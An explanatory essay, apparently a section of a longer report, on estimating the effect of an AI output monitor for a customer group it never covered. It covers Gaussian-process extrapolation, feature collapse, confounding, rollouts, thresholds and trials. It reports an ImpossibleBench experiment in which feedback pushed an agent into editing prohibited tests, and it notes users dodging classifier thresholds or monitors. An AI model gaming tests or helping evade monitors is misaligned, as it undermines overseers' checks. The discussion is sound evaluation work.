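A decision tree divides the covariate space into boxes and predicts one value in each, so a case far outside the data gets the same prediction as one at the edge. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (Wang, He and Hahn, 2022) keeps the trees' predictions within the range of the data and fits a small Gaussian process in each box to predict cases outside that range.

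They first tested this on ordinary prediction, with ten covariates and 200 training points. For test points outside the range of the training data, 90% intervals had the following coverage:

| True function | Trees alone | Trees with Gaussian processes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest of three covariates | 77% | 87% |
| Linear | 58% | 82% |
| Sine wave plus polynomial | 62% | 71% |
| Oscillating function of all ten covariates | 30% | 47% |

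The Gaussian processes helped every time, but coverage never reached 90%, and for the most irregular function more than half the intervals missed.

Wang and colleagues then simulated treatment effects for 500 cases with structural violations: about 20% could never receive the treatment and another 20% always received it. When the effect was the same for everyone, 95% intervals for individual effects contained the true effect 95% to 96% of the time. When the effect varied, this coverage was 77% to 79%, compared with about 76% for trees alone. Coverage for the average effect was 60% to 80% with or without the Gaussian processes, but each of these figures comes from only 20 data sets.

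Adding the Gaussian processes widened the intervals for individual effects by only 4% to 8%. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues fixed the kernel's smoothness in advance, at a value that gives two cases a correlation of 0.95 even when they are a full box-width apart on one covariate. The model therefore treats cases well outside the data as almost interchangeable with cases inside. Trees plus spline had 96% to 99% coverage for individual effects, but its intervals were four to ten times as wide.

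### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

An interval can be useful without correct coverage if it is wider for less reliable estimates. In *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020) tested this with neural networks that recommend a treatment or defer to a human expert. They switched off random parts of each network many times and measured how much its predictions changed. If the predictions for a case varied widely, the network deferred.

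In one test, each case was an image of a handwritten digit. Twos always received the treatment, so there were no untreated twos to compare them with. Nines made up half of all images, and one in nine of them received the treatment. Trimming by propensity would discard many of the nines, even though they were the easiest digit to learn about because there were so many of them. Deferring by uncertainty led to fewer wrong recommendations than trimming did. The developers in group B resemble the nines because only 2% of their conversations had the monitor, but that 2% amounted to 6,000 conversations.

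Another test used data on a programme for infants, with simulated outcomes. Jesson and colleagues removed the children of unmarried mothers, about half of the total, from the training data and then made predictions for everyone. With a pair of networks, one for each arm, the typical error was 2.3 on the cases that remained after half were deferred at random. Deferring by propensity gave the same error, while deferring by uncertainty reduced it to 1.3.

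These tests show that the uncertainty ranked cases well, but they don't show that the intervals had the right width. *FADO* (2026), which tests a neural network that infers causes in simulated systems, shows that uncertainty can rank cases well even when the intervals often miss the truth. The network's 95% intervals, computed by resampling the data, contained the truth 82% of the time in linear systems where the data determined the answer, and 39% of the time where the data did not. In both cases the width still tracked the error closely, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9. A service could use such a method to find unfamiliar kinds of conversation in its log. But the service already knows that C has no monitored conversations, so for C it needs an interval with the right width rather than a ranking.

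### What coverage means for a never-treated group

Like Zhu and colleagues, Nethery and colleagues offer their method only for practical violations of positivity. They assume that the gaps arose by chance, and they say this assumption is generally untestable. Wang and colleagues go further and call the effect irrelevant for people who could never receive the treatment. That view is reasonable when a drug would harm the patient, but not for the exempt firms, because the service could renegotiate their contracts.

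The line between the two kinds of violation is also disputed. Ring and Schomaker argue that the usual examples of structural violations are, more realistically, very strong practical ones. On that view, C has an extremely low chance of monitoring rather than none. But the logs still contain no monitored conversations from C, and the reason its firms were exempted may still make them unusual.

Coverage has to be interpreted differently for group C. If the same month of traffic were repeated many times, the estimate of group A's effect would be almost exactly −1.2 points each time, so C's interval would always run from about −2.29 to +0.83 points (assuming, as before, a distance of one length scale and a prior standard deviation of 1 point). It would contain C's true effect either almost every time or almost never. The monitor cannot lower C's 1.0% harm rate by more than 1 point, so the interval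 misses the true effect only if the monitor raises that rate by more than 0.83 points.

The 95% therefore means that, across many imagined never-treated groups whose effects varied as the prior assumes, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. A service can partly test this by predicting the effect for a group it has data on without using that group's data. If it ignored B's monitored conversations and predicted B's effect from A's, it would get the same interval, −2.29 to +0.83, which contains B's effect of −1.5. One success with an interval about 3 points wide is weak evidence. Repeating the test for 50 topics or countries would give much better evidence, though none of those groups would have had a contract that kept the monitor out.

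### Turning a label into a distance

The prior matters far more for C than it did in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues raised the prior means of the length scale and amplitude from 2 to 8 and tried four kernels, and coverage stayed between 94% and 96% in one setting and at or above 99.8% in the other. Their data could correct a poor prior because they included treated and untreated people with similar covariates, whereas the invented log has no such data for C.

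Moving C from one length scale away from A to two changes C's estimate from −0.73 to −0.16 points. Ending the exemption would therefore appear to prevent most of C's harm at the shorter distance but very little of it at the longer one.

The log contains very little evidence about which distance is right. The model estimates the length scale from only two observed effects, −1.2 in A and −1.5 in B. With a prior standard deviation of 1 point, this pair of effects is only about twice as probable if A and B are one length scale apart as it is if they are two apart. The log also contains no evidence about whether C is as close to A as B is.

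The analyst also has to turn the label "exempt firm" into numbers before the kernel can compute a distance. Cho and colleagues give each category its own column, containing 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and rescale the columns so that they are comparable with continuous covariates. Other codings are common. The next table assumes that the model has placed A and B one length scale apart, and again ignores B's information about C:

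| Coding of the group label | Distance from A to C, in length scales | Estimate for C, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column per group | 1.00 | −0.73 | −2.29 to +0.83 |
| One column per group, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 | 1.31 | −0.51 | −2.28 to +1.26 |
| A single number: A = 1, B = 2, C = 3 | 2.00 | −0.16 | −2.10 to +1.78 |

The rescaled columns put C further away because it has the least traffic. A column with few 1s has a small standard deviation, so rescaling stretches it more. But a group's size is no reason to expect the monitor to work differently there. Coding the groups as a single number puts C two steps from A only because the analyst listed them in that order. Software may apply one of these codings by default, so an analyst can choose between −0.73 and −0.16 without noticing.

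Richer covariates help if they describe how the firms differ, such as in the length and subject of their documents, but any difference the log does not record still counts as zero.

### Models that become more certain away from the data

Some flexible models give narrower intervals for less familiar cases. Cho and colleagues give the example of kernel regularised least squares, which produces nearly the same curve as a Gaussian process. It builds the curve by placing a bump at each data point and adjusting the bumps' heights. Far from the data, every bump is close to zero, so the prediction returns to the overall average whatever the heights are. The standard error measures only uncertainty about the heights, so it also shrinks towards zero.

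Such a model, applied to the monitored arm, would predict the overall monitored rate of 0.81% for a group very far from A and B, with almost no uncertainty. For C, that would imply an effect of −0.19 points with a tiny margin of error. A Gaussian process can make the same prediction but keeps its full prior uncertainty, because it also allows for curves that do not return to the average.

Approximations to a Gaussian process can lose this property on large data sets. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compares two of them on data with a gap in the middle. One method, random Fourier features, builds every function from a fixed number of waves. With 1,000 training points, its interval was wide inside the gap, but with 1 million it was as narrow inside the gap as outside it. This can happen because enough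 data anywhere can determine the height of every wave, and therefore the prediction everywhere. The other method, which summarises the data with a small set of representative points, gave an interval of similar width in the gap for both data sizes. The invented log has 1 million conversations, so the choice of approximation could determine whether C's interval is wide.

### When learned features put unlike cases together

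Raw text has no obvious measure of distance, so analysts often use a neural network to turn each message into a list of numbers, called features, and apply the Gaussian process to these features. If the network gives two very different messages nearly the same features, the Gaussian process treats them as the same case. Van Amersfoort and colleagues study this problem, known as feature collapse.

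Training the network and the Gaussian process together can encourage the network to give different inputs similar features. The training objective rewards a good fit to the data and penalises complexity, measured by the log determinant of the covariance matrix. That determinant shrinks when many inputs have similar features. Once the model fits the training data well, moving the features closer together can improve the objective further, and nothing in the objective prevents unfamiliar inputs from getting features similar to those of the training data.

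In their main test, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained models to classify photographs of objects, then also tested them on photographs of house numbers. They measured how often a model was less certain about a random house number than about a random object. For an unconstrained model, this happened 49.8% of the time, which is about chance. The model still classified 93.6% of the objects correctly, so an analyst who checked only its accuracy would have missed the problem. For a constrained version, the figure was 95.9%. The two versions used different network designs, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

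The constraint keeps distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs. It also helped with treatment effects. On the infant data without unmarried mothers, deferring the most uncertain half of cases gave an error of 1.05, compared with 1.63 for deferring at random. van Amersfoort and colleagues caution that their method still does not guarantee correct uncertainty, partly because some layers of their network do not satisfy the constraint. They tested images and tables of numbers, not text.

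Feature collapse would be particularly misleading for C. Suppose the firms' documents are really two length scales from consumer chats, but a network trained on A's and B's outcomes places them only a quarter of a length scale away. The estimate for C would move from −0.16 to −1.16 points, and the interval would narrow from [−2.10, +1.78] to [−1.65, −0.68]. The analyst would be certain that the monitor helps the firms, and would estimate a reduction in harm larger than their entire harm rate.

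One check is to train a classifier to tell C's conversations from A's, first using the original text and then using only the features. If it succeeds with the text but fails with the features, the network has discarded whatever distinguishes the firms. That is harmless only if the difference does not affect how well the monitor works, which cannot be determined from the log.

### Hidden confounding

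A Gaussian process interval makes no allowance for unmeasured confounding, because its width does not depend on why cases received or lacked the treatment.

Suppose the true effect in group B is −0.5 points, and the logs show −1.5 because careful developers were the ones who opted in. With 6,000 monitored conversations and a prior standard deviation of 1 point, B's interval runs from about −1.77 to −1.15 and excludes the true effect. More data from B would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The error would also spread to group C, whose estimate would be −0.91 points instead of −0.30 if B were the only source of information about C and lay one length scale away.

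Most of the tests above could not reveal this weakness, because Zhu, Nethery, Jesson and their colleagues assume no unmeasured confounding. But *FADO* included systems with hidden confounders, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 72% of the time.

A Gaussian process can help correct confounding if there is experimental evidence about the size of the confounding. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) describes a method that estimates the effect from observational data and adds a correction that a Gaussian process learns from an experiment. The method's guarantee requires the true correction to be a typical draw from the prior, with a known limit on how steeply it changes. To apply the method to the developers, the service would have to randomise the monitor for some of them and assume that the bias varies smoothly across the rest.

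### The case for a stated prior

Defenders of Gaussian processes accept that the interval depends on assumptions, but argue that this is true of every extrapolation. Linear regression, for example, computes its interval as if the same line were certain to continue beyond the data. Cho and colleagues argue that a Gaussian process makes the assumption explicit in a kernel that readers can inspect and replace. They see it as a middle ground between ignoring uncertainty about the model and reporting only the worst case.

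*Let Time Tell* (2026) adds a mathematical argument, developed for data over time. It sets a limit, B, on how large and irregular the unknown function can be, as measured by the kernel. The half-width of the Gaussian process band then equals the largest possible error within that limit, and no other estimator using the same data has a smaller worst-case error. This interpretation doesn't require assuming that the function was drawn at random from the prior. With B set to 1.96 and C one length scale from A, the half-width is 1.56 points, the same as for the 95% credible interval. But the data do not determine B, just as they did not determine the smoothness constant for the bounds.

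Intervals can still have high coverage when the smoothness limit is set too low. In Koo and colleagues' simulations of treatments that vary in amount, intervals based on half the correct limit had 97% coverage, and those based on a quarter of it had 93%. Part of each effect in those simulations came from within the range of the data, which limits the error a wrong setting can cause. This also applies to the average effect in the invented month, because C has only 10% of the traffic.

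As the distance between A and C rises from half a length scale to three, the estimated average effect moves only from −1.28 to −1.17 points, and its interval always excludes zero. At one length scale, the prior standard deviation would have to reach about 8 points before the interval included zero. Readers can therefore accept that the average effect is negative without agreeing on an exact prior, unless they think the monitor could plausibly change C's harm rate by that much.

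For C alone, the prior determines the conclusion, so an analyst should report the estimate and state that its interval excludes zero only if the prior correlation is above 0.85. The service can then consider whether a monitor built for consumer chat would work almost as predictably on the firms' documents.

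## How can rollouts, thresholds and small trials supply the missing comparison?

So far, every estimate of the monitor's effect on the exempt firms (group C) has depended on other customers' data or on assumptions. The service could create a direct comparison by monitoring a small random share of the firms' traffic. If it can't randomise, it can sometimes use a classifier's threshold or a launch date to make a comparison, but this requires stronger assumptions and often covers fewer users.

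### A small trial among the exempt firms

Suppose the firms agree to a one-month trial in which chance selects 5% of their conversations for monitoring. C's propensity rises from 0 to 0.05, so positivity holds, and random selection rules out confounding. If 20 of the 5,000 monitored conversations are harmful (0.4%), compared with 1.0% of the other 95,000, the estimated effect in C is −0.6 points. Its standard error is

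√(0.004 × 0.996 / 5,000 + 0.010 × 0.990 / 95,000) = 0.00095,

or 0.095 points, which gives a 95% interval of −0.6 ± 0.19.

Since C has a tenth of the traffic, the trial adds only about ±0.02 points of uncertainty to the average effect, which is now −1.23. Before the trial, the worst-case range for that average was 10 points wide.

With the trial data included, the assumed distance between A and C also no longer matters much. The Gaussian process estimate for C is −0.602 points if they are one length scale apart and −0.596 if they are two length scales apart.

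Monitoring half of C's traffic would narrow the interval only to ±0.10. Monitoring 1% would widen it to ±0.40, and the monitored rate would be based on about four harmful conversations.

These figures treat conversations as independent, but repeated conversations by the same user can widen the interval. If the service assigns the monitor by user, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between outcomes of the same user's conversations. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the interval is ±0.26. Assigning the monitor by firm can widen the interval much more. If C consists of 40 equal firms and two get the monitor, a correlation of only 0.01 between outcomes within a firm widens it to about ±0.95.

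Some firms may refuse to take part. If those that agree have 60% of C's traffic, the worst-case range for the average effect shrinks from 10 points to 4. If the monitor never adds harm on average and the refusing firms also have a harm rate of 1.0%, the range shrinks to 0.04 points. The trial still wouldn't measure the effect on the firms that refused, which may have refused because the monitor would disrupt their work.

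### Staged rollouts

A service that intends to monitor everyone eventually can run a trial with little extra work by choosing at random who is monitored first. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) describes a stepped-wedge design, in which users who receive a feature at one stage keep it at the next. Most technology companies use this design for phased releases because it keeps the product consistent for each user.

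The analyst should compare users within each stage of the rollout. Suppose C has 25,000 conversations a week, and the service monitors 5% of them in the first week and 50% in the second. The unmonitored harm rate rises from 1.0% to 2.0% between the weeks, and the monitor removes 60% of harm in both. The effect is −0.6 percentage points in the first week and −1.2 in the second, for an average of −0.9. Pooling the weeks gives −0.58, because most monitored conversations come from the second week, when harm was more common.

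*Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) finds that when treated units stay treated, expanding treatment at a constant rate gives nearly the most precise estimate. Safety may call for expanding monitoring more cautiously. The framework in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) tracks outcomes continuously and expands, holds or reverses the rollout in response. It can set the pace using a Bayesian estimate of risk.

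A rollout can also help when users affect one another. Suppose unmonitored users have a harm rate of 1%, while monitored users learn ways around the monitor from each other, so their rate is 0.4% plus 0.2 percentage points times the monitored share of traffic. In a trial that monitors 5% of traffic, the monitored users' harm rate would be 0.59 points lower than the others', but monitoring everyone would lower overall harm by only 0.4 points. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (2022) proposes measuring everyone's outcomes before treatment and again after each stage. Overall harm would be 1.00% with no monitoring, 0.86% with a quarter of traffic monitored and 0.75% with half. A quadratic curve through those points correctly predicts 0.6% at full monitoring, provided that nothing else changes between stages.

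Once the monitored share reaches 100%, the comparison ends. To keep measuring the effect, a service has to leave a small random group unmonitored.

### Randomising within an AI agent's task

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a safeguard may help at some steps but not at others. In the experiment by Sawarni and colleagues, a coin flip at every eligible step decides whether to intervene, so one run of the agent contains several small experiments. They used three benchmarks:

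| Benchmark | Agent's task | Intervention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail | Serve simulated shop customers | A stronger model reviews a tool call | Task success |
| ToolSandbox | Operate a simulated phone | A stronger model reviews a tool call | Score for meeting the task's requirements |
| ImpossibleBench | Solve coding problems, some with contradictory tests | Feedback urges the agent to edit the tests, which is prohibited | Rule violation |

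Averages often hid where review was useful. In the shop, review had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 5.5's information lookups overall, but it improved task success when the agent looked up account details. On the phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's time and calculation calls raised its score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the tool in that category that converts a date and time into a timestamp, the gain was 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6).

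In ImpossibleBench, the intervention was adversarial feedback, used to test how easily the agent, Qwen3.5 Flash, could be pushed into violations. The feedback raised the violation rate by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 after the fifth, when one attempt remained. The increase was only 0.3 points when fewer than half the tests passed, but 5.7 points when at least 80% passed. A developer who can review only some agents might therefore focus on those that have almost finished.

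The effect of reviewing one call depends on later reviews, so Sawarni and colleagues estimate it both with later reviews assigned at random and with no later reviews. They also estimate the gain from a whole policy, such as reviewing every order lookup. They checked these estimates for nine policies in the shop by running each policy 456 times. For eight of the nine, the result fell within the model-based interval.

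The results for individual tools are better for choosing what to test next than for setting policy. ToolSandbox had 49 overlapping groups of calls, so even if review did nothing, about two of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance. The agents were also relatively small models, tested on benchmarks that frontier models may have saturated.

Arena, a platform that ranks AI models, already uses a similar design with real users. It randomly selects the main model for each agent session with known probabilities, and it recorded 128,244 sessions in one week. Arena uses this design to compare models, but a service could randomly assign a monitor to sessions in the same way.

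### Using the randomness already in a model

Chatbots generate their replies partly at random, so developers may already have usable experiments. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) calls each interaction a "micro experiment" and proposes also logging a reply that the model could have given but did not, and how probable that reply was relative to the one the user saw.

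An analyst studying refusals would keep the conversations in which one logged reply refuses and the other answers, then compare users who saw the refusal with those who saw the answer. If the two replies were not equally likely, the analyst would weight each conversation by the inverse of the probability of the reply shown. Kireyev used the same kind of randomness, but had to assume that the covariates captured every common cause of refusal and continued use. Recorded probabilities remove the need for that assumption, because a hidden jailbreak phrase is present whichever reply the model happens to give.

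If the developer did not log probabilities, it can rerun the same model on the same prompt. Athey and colleagues keep sampling until the kind of reply the user saw has appeared a set number of times. If the user saw a refusal, the set number is five, and the fifth refusal comes on the twentieth run, the weight is 20/5 = 4. Weights calculated this way are correct on average. They recommend stopping after five to ten matches and excluding prompts for which one kind of reply is almost certain, since those have practically no overlap.

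The reruns must use the same model version, prompt and settings as the original conversation. An analyst can partly check this by testing whether, among prompts refused in 30% of reruns, about 30% of users originally received a refusal. The estimate could cover the firms in C, because they use the same model, but it doesn't measure the effect of the output monitor, which never ran on their conversations.

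### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Many safeguards switch on when a classifier's score crosses a threshold. The propensity is then 0 on one side and 1 on the other, but if the threshold is 0.8, a request that scores 0.799 is probably much like one that scores 0.801. Regression discontinuity uses this similarity to estimate the safeguard's effect at the threshold. It mainly assumes that average outcomes with and without the safeguard would change smoothly with the score at the threshold, which requires that no other intervention starts at the same score.

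On Facebook, automated moderation hides a comment when its score passes one threshold and deletes it when the score passes a higher one. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million comments that American adults made in the summer of 2022. The score came from a classifier for violence and incitement. Because user reports and other systems also affected moderation, crossing a threshold changed the probability of deletion without determining it. The effect in such a "fuzzy" design is

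(jump in the average outcome) / (jump in the probability of treatment).

If crossing a threshold raised the probability of treatment from 10% to 70% and lowered harm by 0.6 points, the effect on cases whose treatment depended on the threshold would be −0.6 / 0.6 = −1 point.

In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion reduced later moderation actions by 0.95 from an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. Most of this reduction remained when Horta Ribeiro and colleagues left out the original commenter, so deletion also changed other people's behaviour. After a deletion, users with no recent violations had 0.12 fewer moderation actions in the next week than the average of 0.23 just below the threshold. They also posted less at first, but this faded within a month. Hiding comments had no clear effect on later behaviour.

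These results are good evidence that a threshold can be used to estimate a safeguard's effect on real users, but only near that threshold. The deletion estimate also compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving a comment up. For a risk classifier, the most dangerous requests usually score far above the threshold, where the log contains no untreated cases. A developer could get both treated and untreated cases across a wider range of scores by randomising the safeguard, for example between 0.7 and 0.9.

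The estimate depends on predicting outcomes at the threshold, where the data on each side end. Cho and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian process to each side and subtract one prediction from the other. In simulations with 500 cases and no relationship between score and outcome on either side, their 95% intervals contained the true effect 97% to 99% of the time. Intervals from a standard method were about as wide but contained it 91% to 94% of the time. With 100 cases, the Gaussian process's typical error was roughly half that of the standard method.

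They also tested false thresholds, where there should be no jump. In data on US House elections, where the real threshold is half the vote, the standard method produced apparent effects at vote shares of 35% and 65%. Analysts studying a safeguard can run the same check at scores where nothing changes.

Thresholds are harder to analyse when they apply repeatedly to the same user, as they may in ChatGPT's age prediction, because being treated once can affect later scores. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) avoids defining a separate effect for every possible treatment history. It builds on an interpretation of the ordinary threshold estimate as the effect of a small change in policy, such as moving the threshold slightly.

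### When everyone switches on the same day

If the service ended every firm's exemption on one date, it could forecast what would have happened without the change and compare the forecast with the actual outcomes. This design, called an interrupted time series, estimates the effect on those firms after the switch. Because the switch doesn't create overlap, the design relies on extrapolation to fill in the missing outcomes.

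Suppose C's harm rate falls from 1.0% to 0.4% between two months of 100,000 conversations each. If we count only sampling error, the estimated effect is −0.6 ± 0.07 points, which looks more precise than the 5% trial. But if the month-to-month change in C's harm rate normally has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the interval is about ±0.40. A single earlier month isn't enough to estimate that variation, and OpenAI's before-and-after figures have the same weakness.

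Cho and colleagues forecast with a Gaussian process whose kernel combines a long-term trend, a yearly cycle and smooth local changes. They applied it to handgun background checks after the US Supreme Court struck down Washington DC's handgun ban in June 2008. Checks there rose well above the forecast. In Vermont, the counts in many months were surprising if the forecast assumed a linear trend, but not if it allowed a quadratic one. The data from before the ruling were not enough to tell which trend would have continued.

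The method also assumes that no other relevant event happened after the switch. Barack Obama's election and inauguration fell within the year after the ruling and could have affected handgun sales, although the increase in Washington seemed to begin earlier.

This assumption is hard to defend for a chatbot, because products change constantly. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) ran eight rounds of A/B tests on the instructions given to Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They estimated that the changes increased the share of users who returned the next day by 13.2%, after correcting for having kept the version with the best result in each round. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but they declined to treat that as confirmation because the app was also changing in other ways.

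A comparison group can reveal some of these changes. If the harm rate among unmonitored consumers in group A fell by 0.2 points in the month the firms switched, the service might subtract that fall and estimate the effect in C as −0.4 points instead of −0.6. This assumes that C's harm rate would have changed by the same amount as A's.

### What the log has to record

| Design | Whose effect it identifies | What the log needs |
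|---|---|---|
| Trial in the exempt group | Participating firms | Each assignment and its probability, with codes for user and firm |
| Staged rollout | Eligible users, while some remain unmonitored | The monitored share at each stage, with dates |
| Threshold | Cases near the threshold | The exact score, the threshold in force and any overrides |
| Switch-on date | Everyone who switched, after that date | A long series of earlier outcomes and the dates of other changes |
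| The model's own randomness | Conversations that could have gone either way | The alternative reply and its relative probability, or what is needed to rerun the model |

Assignment probabilities matter most when they vary. Suppose a tenth of C's conversations are risky and have a harm rate of 6%, while the rest have a rate of 0.44%. To learn more about the risky ones, the service monitors 20% of them and 2% of the others. Even if the monitor did nothing, the harm rate would be 3.4% in monitored conversations and 0.9% in unmonitored ones, so the monitor would seem to cause harm. Weighting by the logged probabilities removes this error, even if the service has deleted the risk scores.

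If a rule has no randomness, the log should contain the rule itself. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) shows how to find comparisons in the decisions of any algorithm that the analyst can simulate. For each case, the analyst runs the algorithm on many slightly altered versions of the input and averages the treatment probabilities. The effect is identified only where that average stays strictly between 0 and 1 as the alterations shrink. The average is about 0.5 near a simple threshold, but it is 0 for the exempt firms, because small changes to a conversation do not change the contract.

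Narita and Yata applied the method to US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a naive regression, each extra million dollars was associated with a hospital taking 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. After accounting for the eligibility rule, they found that the funding had little or no effect. A developer that changes its thresholds without saving the old ones cannot make this correction.

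### Contracts, privacy and ethics

If a contract forbids the trial, the service could instead offer a random half of the firms an incentive, such as a discount, to accept the monitor. If the offer raised the monitored share of traffic from 0 to 20% and lowered harm by 0.12 points, the effect among firms that accepted would be −0.12 / 0.2 = −0.6 points. With only 40 firms, this estimate would be very noisy, and it would not apply to the firms that declined.

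Privacy terms may be easier to satisfy because the estimate needs only four numbers: the total conversations and the harmful conversations in each arm. A firm could grade its own conversations and send the service those counts. If the terms allow it, the service could also run the monitor on C's stored conversations without blocking anything. If the monitor flagged 600 of the 1,000 harmful answers, that would suggest an effect of about −0.6 points, but it would not show what users do after a block.

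Users can sometimes test a safeguard without the developer's involvement. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that flags problems such as flattery and overconfidence. After two weeks, nearly all reported being more aware of AI's potential harms, but this did not necessarily change their behaviour. A randomised version could measure the effect on people willing to install such a tool, who may be more cautious than most.

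The ethical objection to randomising is strongest when the experiment removes protection. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues avoided an experiment partly because leaving some users unmoderated could expose others to harm, and malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation. In the invented month, leaving half of group A's conversations unmonitored leads to 3,600 more harmful conversations. Leaving 2% unmonitored would reduce that to 144, but would widen the interval for A's effect from ±0.06 to ±0.25 points.

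A trial in group C extends protection instead. If the monitor works as assumed, the trial prevents about 30 harmful conversations. It could still hurt firms by blocking their legitimate security work, so the service should agree in advance on how much disruption would end the trial.

### When users change groups

Users may avoid a safeguard. Suppose the monitor does nothing, and the 5,000 conversations assigned to it include 50 harmful ones. Users move 1,000 of these conversations, including 30 of the harmful ones, to an unmonitored account. The remaining 4,000 have a harm rate of 0.5%, so comparing conversations by whether the monitor actually ran would make it appear to halve the harm. Comparing them by their original assignment gives the correct answer of zero, but only if the log links the second account to the first.

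Thresholds have a similar weakness. Users who discover what triggers a classifier can reword their requests to score just below the threshold, and those users may be the most determined to cause harm. Requests just above and just below the threshold would then no longer be alike. An unusual cluster of scores just below the threshold is a warning sign, but analysts can look for it only if the log records exact scores.
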